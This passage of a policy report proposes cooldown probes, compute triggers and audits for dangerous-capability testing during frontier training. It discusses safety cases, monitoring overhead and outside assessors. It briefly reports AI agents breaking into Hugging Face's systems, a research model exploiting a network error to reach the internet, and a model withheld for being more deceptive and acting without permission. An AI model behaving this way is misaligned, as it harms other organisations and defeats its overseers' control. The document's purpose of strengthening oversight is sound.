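| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

The reply holds for large changes but not for small ones. When the 4-billion-parameter model's general pretraining doubled, its score after fine-tuning nearly doubled, and its score after RL rose by a similar factor. When the 1-billion-parameter model went from 80 to 160 billion tokens, its score after fine-tuning rose slightly, but its score after RL fell slightly.

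A change in score is not enough for a safety decision, which depends on how close the model is to the warning level. A developer can estimate the missing part from its last released model. It applies the light recipe to that model's cooled base and records the score $s_0$. The fully trained release scored $f_0$. If the new probe scores $s$ with the same light recipe, a cautious forecast for its fully trained version is

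$$\hat f=\max\!\left(s+f_0-s_0,\ \frac{s\,f_0}{s_0}\right).$$

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results at 80 billion tokens predict a score of 30.6% at 160 billion, but the actual score was 27.8%. For the smaller model, the same method predicts 19.0% at 160 billion and 21.0% at 320 billion, but the actual scores were 17.5% and 20.1%. All three forecasts were slightly too high, which is safer than being too low. However, three predictions from models this small are weak support, and Qi and colleagues did not study tool use, coding or other RL methods.

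The forecast can fail badly when the model's success rate after the light recipe is close to zero. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task 1% of the time. If further pretraining raises the rate per step to 85%, it completes the task 4% of the time. If full RL removes three quarters of the per-step errors in both models, their success rates on the task become 36% and 47%. The light probe shows a rise of 3 points, which a small test would probably miss, while the fully trained version improves by 11. Testers need some easier tasks, or credit for completed steps, to detect progress when the model rarely completes the full task.

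A fixed recipe also becomes outdated. Anthropic's 2024 policy informally estimates that post-training improvements were worth a factor of 3 in effective compute each year. If the probe uses a year-old recipe, that factor and a fourfold trigger interval multiply to 12, twice the sixfold buffer, even if the trunk does not run ahead. A three-month-old recipe would be behind by a factor of about 1.3 and leave room for the trunk to run ahead by a factor of 1.14. When the developer updates the recipe, it should apply both the old and new versions to the same checkpoint so that earlier scores remain comparable.

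Cooldown still matters when the fine-tuning recipe is fixed. Qi and colleagues compared models that completed training at 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and gave them all the same fine-tuning. On the easiest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the share solved in 16 attempts was 17.9% for the completed 20-billion-token model and 18.0% for the 40-billion-token one. For the unfinished checkpoints, it fell from 11.4% to 9.4%. A tester who skipped the cooldown would have underestimated the model and seen a decline that the completed models did not show. Yano and colleagues, who tuned the fine-tuning rate separately for each model, got different results.

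Given these limits, the light recipe works best as a filter. If the forecast or a rare success comes near the warning level, the developer can spend about $46 million more on RL at 10% before letting the trunk continue. This is still less than the full RL run, so the developer needs to test further once that run begins.

### Triggers inside an RL run

A trigger based on total compute would almost never require a test during RL. Suppose RL compute grows from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute. Total compute then grows from 1.01 to 2 times pretraining compute, so even a rule that required a test at each doubling from the start of this interval would require none. If the developer counted only RL compute, starting at 1% of pretraining compute, a fourfold rule would require tests at 4%, 16% and 64%.

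Those triggers would measure something different from the ones in pretraining, because a fourfold increase in RL compute has no known equivalent in pretraining compute. Anthropic's definition of effective compute by performance does not solve this, because the conversion depends on the task. In *EvoLM*, RL raised the mathematics score of the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion tokens by 5.9 points, while four times as much general pretraining raised its fine-tuned score by 2.0. By that measure, RL was worth more than a fourfold increase in pretraining data. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, RL added 2.1 points and the extra pretraining added nothing, so no amount of pretraining in that range would match it. A developer would therefore have to choose tasks close to the hazard it is worried about.

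WSD branching does not carry over directly to RL either. In pretraining, the branch and the trunk can train on the same text, so the learning rate can be the only difference between them. In RL, each copy learns from its own attempts, so the two soon train on different data. The evidence for the cooldown also concerns text-prediction loss, which RL does not aim to reduce. No one appears to have shown that lowering the learning rate late in an RL run reveals hidden ability in the same predictable way.

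The developer may not need a cooldown during RL, because an RL checkpoint can already attempt tasks. Testers can copy it, reduce its refusals and test it directly. They should still check whether a training problem caused any low score. When Qi and colleagues used 350,000 or more examples for RL, scores dropped sharply because the models' answers had grown too long for their context window, the maximum length of text they could handle. A hazard test at that point would have been falsely reassuring. Testing an earlier checkpoint as well, or allowing longer answers, would help expose the problem.

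OpenAI has recently tied its reviews to stages of work instead of compute ratios. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller training runs and evaluations. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. A pretraining probe could inform the decision whether to begin RL, and direct tests of RL checkpoints could inform the decision whether to continue.

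## Whether cooldown probes could become a standard requirement

A frontier developer could afford a fourfold rule with 10% cooldowns. In the example run that ends at ten times the last model's effective compute, the rule adds 4.4% to the run's compute, or 5.3% to its cost when light post-training, automated tests and staff are included. In 2026 OpenAI accepted safety costs that were probably at least as large. It is less certain that developers would learn enough from a probe to justify a rule, or that an outsider could check whether they had followed it.

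### Costs that OpenAI has already accepted

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its automated monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute a model uses to produce its output), though this varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson described the overhead as an internal research cost.

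The 20% can't be set directly against the 4.4%, which is a share of a pretraining run, where there is no output to monitor. To put the two on one scale, suppose that RL uses $R$ times as much compute as pretraining, and that 70% of it goes into generating the model's attempts. Monitoring then adds

$$0.2\times0.7\times R=0.14R$$

of the pretraining compute. That is 14% if RL matches pretraining and 1.4% if RL is a tenth as large. Monitoring overtakes the fourfold cooldown once RL exceeds about a third of pretraining. The 70% is an assumption, and the sum leaves out monitored evaluations and internal use, which would raise it.

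OpenAI also lost time when it paused RL training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a network configuration error to reach the internet. RL training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

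Idling a 90-day run would waste 15.6% of its compute over 14 days or 12.2% over 11 days, compared with 4.4% for the cooldown. But OpenAI's pauses affected RL, not pretraining, and it ran smaller training jobs during the first one, so the real loss was probably lower. Both pauses also followed emergencies, and a company that accepts a delay after its agents have broken into another firm may not accept one in every run.

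These comparisons make it hard to argue that an overhead of 4.4% is too much. They support a twofold rule less strongly, since its 15.6% overhead would equal a two-week stoppage in each run.

### What a rule would add

In the 90-day run, a developer that pauses the trunk for the cooldown gets its result on day 54. Testing only the finished model, with the same 14-day evaluation, would give a first result on day 104. The probe therefore gives a warning 50 days earlier, with 44% of the run's compute still unused. That leaves time to strengthen security, prepare safeguards or change the training data.

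A developer could do all this without a rule, but the three developers that published trigger ratios all later dropped them. A developer that runs probes when its rivals don't also gives them a few days' lead. A shared requirement would impose the same delay on everyone.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, strengthens the case. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, the loss on a fixed set of held-out text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. GPT-4's base model scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which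 ones.

A limit of this kind is difficult to enforce during a run without cooling a branch. Suppose developers agree to stop at a loss of 0.70, and an uncooled trunk's loss is 2% higher than a finished model's would be. When the trunk's loss reaches 0.70, a model finished from that point would have a loss of about 0.686, already past the limit. The developer would therefore have to stop the trunk at about 0.714. The 2% is only an illustration, and cooling a branch is the direct way to measure the true gap. This branch needs no post-training or hazard tests, so it would take little more compute than the cooldown.

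A probe also produces a cooled branch, which is a fixed set of weights with a record of how the developer made it. An assessor can test this branch again months later, even though training has continued on the trunk.

### Objections to a rule

Critics can fairly object that the worst hazards may arise in RL, after the last pretraining probe. OpenAI's loss figures partly support this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A loss-based trigger might have required almost no tests in those years. The objection is weaker for 2026 models because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. The flat loss figures may also partly reflect a change in tokenization.

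In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI hopes to run further RL on the same base model and build later models from it. Several releases, each with different RL, would then rely on one pretraining probe. A requirement should therefore state that passing a probe permits only further pretraining, and that RL runs need their own tests.

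Frequent tests could also displace better ones, a concern that led Anthropic to lengthen its calendar interval in 2024. At a ratio of 4, the example run has only one probe, so the burden is modest. The opposite objection is that 4 is too loose. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that risk could therefore change within a threefold increase, which would favour OpenAI's twofold rule.

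The reasoning is sound. If compute grows by a factor of $w$ between an ability's first signs and its full strength, a rule with ratio $r$ guarantees $\ln w/\ln r$ tests in that stretch, rounded down. For $w=5$, a fourfold rule guarantees one test and a twofold rule two. For $w=3$, a fourfold rule guarantees none and a twofold rule one. But in-context learning is only one case, and not itself a hazard, so it is weak evidence for tripling the number of probes in every run. A developer could start with a ratio of 4 and move to 2 once a probe shows early signs of a hazard. In the example, this would add a second branch at 80% of the run and raise the overhead from 4.4% to 13.3%, but only in runs where a probe had shown such signs.

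A rule written around WSD would also fit badly with cosine runs and future schedules. It would be better to specify what the branch must achieve and allow any schedule that achieves it. For example, the rule could require the developer to show that the branch's loss is within half a percent of what the developer's own scaling curve predicts for a finished model with the same compute. On the exponent assumed earlier, half a percent of loss corresponds to about 10% in effective compute, which a sixfold buffer can absorb.

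Developers will say that the records would expose trade secrets. An auditor needs to know the compute, the learning rate and something about the data. Anthropic treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Disclosure also raises a non-commercial concern. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a heavily redacted study of the pace of Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speedup would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

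A developer can keep its records from the public and still be audited, because the auditor can work on the developer's machines and publish only whether each term was met. Developers can also release more than they usually do. OpenAI has published loss figures that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as data leading developers normally guard closely.

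For smaller developers, the problem is fixed costs. The compute for a cooldown shrinks with the run, but the staff and automated tests in the earlier budget cost 3.5 million dollars whatever the size of the model. That is 0.3% of the cost of the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run, 1.7% for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 17% for one of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Requiring probes only for runs of at least $10^{26}$ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to treat a model as frontier, would keep the burden small. This threshold should apply to the planned total, because the first trigger may come before the run has used that much compute. Developers planning smaller runs could follow METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that begins with low-cost preliminary evaluations.

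### Safety cases, staged reviews and outside assessors

By late 2026, OpenAI was organising its safety work around documents and stages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries developed the practice, and OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September adapt it to frontier RL runs. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

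*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedures in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The guidelines cover RL training only, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

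The staged reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November don't fill the gap before RL, because pretraining happens entirely in the research stage, before the first review. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, so it has at least accepted the principle of waiting for evidence.

A good reason to prefer stages to compute triggers is that a model's access to tools, networks and users largely determines what harm it can do, and that access changes from one stage to the next. A trunk in pretraining has no users or tools, so the immediate danger is that someone steals its weights. If the developer secures the run from the first step as it would secure a dangerous model, it removes much of that danger, and a probe then mainly gives it more time to prepare.

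That time is still valuable, because a staged review comes when the model is ready and the pressure to proceed is greatest. A probe's result could go into the safety case for the RL run that follows. But a developer with strong security from the start has less need to limit the run-ahead, so a requirement could relax that limit and let the developer cool the branch on a small share of its chips.

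Outside assessors now have some of the access that an audit of probes would need. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can include model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. The newsletter thezvi gives the terms of each agreement:

| Assessor | Subject | Relevant access |
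|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected training checkpoints and unreleased models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Relevant checkpoints and training records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations after post-training | Selected unreleased models and evaluation results |
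| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, including during training runs | Internal models and systems |

None of the assessors is assigned to test pretraining checkpoints for dangerous capabilities at set compute intervals. Their access is also narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

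The power to withhold records would damage a probe audit more than a lack of access to messages would, because an auditor can't confirm that a cooldown took place without seeing the learning-rate log. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

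Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors and letting them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The exceptions to this access include some details of model architecture, which could matter for a compute trigger because the formula $C\approx 6ND$ uses the number of active parameters, $N$.

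### Legal duties during training

No known law requires dangerous-capability tests at fixed compute intervals during training. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, but it is voluntary and lets each developer choose its own trigger points.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that wrote a fourfold trigger into its framework could make that trigger a legal obligation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements.

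OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and the European rules, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. An unfinished trunk that nobody uses is neither. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its duties, and a court or regulator could disagree. It is unconfirmed whether New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 could require tests during a run, so anyone drafting a requirement should check the final wording of both.

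New federal legislation is possible but uncertain. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory, capability-based safety rules. After the November elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judged that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. He thinks it will be hard to reach the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto.

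An industry standard may come sooner than legislation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could require probes without a new law, though it would have less power to enforce the requirement.

### A draft requirement

The draft below uses the figures from the earlier calculations. They are starting points for a pilot.

| Term | Draft | Main check by the auditor |
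|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Runs planned to use more than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Compare the training plan with the chips reserved for it |
| Trigger ratio | 4, or 2 after early signs of a hazard; use the FLOP count or the loss, whichever gives the earlier date | Recalculate compute from training logs and chip-hours |
| Anchor model | The last model to go through full testing | Retest the stored model and check its recorded compute |
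| Minimum cooldown | 10% of all steps up to the end of the branch, on the planned final data; also 20% at the first probe | Read the learning-rate log, measure the loss and rerun part of the branch |
| Post-training recipe | Fixed before the fork, with RL using at least 1% of the branch's compute | Try to beat the developer's score |
| Maximum run-ahead | 1.5 from fork to decision | Divide the trunk's compute at the decision by its compute at the fork |
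| Positive result | Pause the trunk until the safeguards written down before the fork are in place | Compare dated records and hold a drill |
| Retained checkpoints | The fork, several earlier trunk checkpoints, the cooled branch and the model after post-training, for a year after release | Compare the files with fingerprints taken at the time |

The trigger date is the hardest item to verify because it depends on the efficiency multiplier $a$, and a developer can postpone a test by choosing a low value. An auditor could train two small models, one with the anchor's recipe and one with the new recipe. At $10^{22}$ FLOP each, the two would together use 0.004% of the compute of a $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run. Comparing them would reveal if $a$ had been greatly understated, but would miss an improvement that appears only in large models. Testing on whichever date comes first, the one set by FLOP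 or the one set by loss, gives some protection against missing such an improvement.

If the auditor can't see the architecture, they can estimate compute from chip-hours instead, though less precisely. An auditor who assumes 40% utilization when the true figure is 50% will underestimate compute by a fifth. The developer could avoid this problem by showing the auditor the number of active parameters and nothing else about the design.

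The run-ahead is much easier to check. If the batch size hasn't changed, the auditor needs only the step where the probe forked and the step the trunk had reached when the decision was made. In the worked example, these are 667,000 and 926,000, so the run-ahead is 1.39, which is within the limit. After a switch to a ratio of 2, the limit could rise to 2, and each result would still arrive before the next trigger.

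The auditor can check the cooldown by measuring the loss of the fork and the branch on text the developer didn't choose, then comparing the drop in loss with the drops in earlier probes at the same learning rate. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 100 million tokens through a model with 50 billion active parameters take $10^{19}$ FLOP, or about seven H100-hours. For stronger evidence, the developer can save the branch at each tenth of the cooldown, and the auditor can pick one of these segments at random and rerun it. The rerun's loss curve should closely match the original. For the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run, the rerun would cost about 4.6 million dollars, or 0.4% of the run.

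Even if a cooldown probe is run properly, a weak post-training recipe could make the model look less capable than it is. The auditor should therefore get access to a copy of the cooled branch on the developer's own machines, and a fixed budget to find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the auditor's score is clearly higher than the developer's, the auditor's score should be used. With 400 independent tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two results has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

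A positive result must trigger an action the developer chose in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework is a partial example, since it requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's highest risk level, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that can halt further model outputs from research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop command. Stopping a pretraining run is simpler, since the developer can save a checkpoint and end the job. A drill would mainly test who has the authority to give the order and how long they take to give it.

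The auditor can hold a cryptographic hash of each retained checkpoint. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file and reveals nothing useful about the weights. The developer would store the checkpoints where no one can overwrite them, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend for its agents' transcripts. Eight full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take about 120 terabytes. A year later, the auditor could apply newer elicitation methods to the same branch and compare the scores. That would give the first direct measurement of how much a light probe misses, and a basis for changing the recipe or the buffer.
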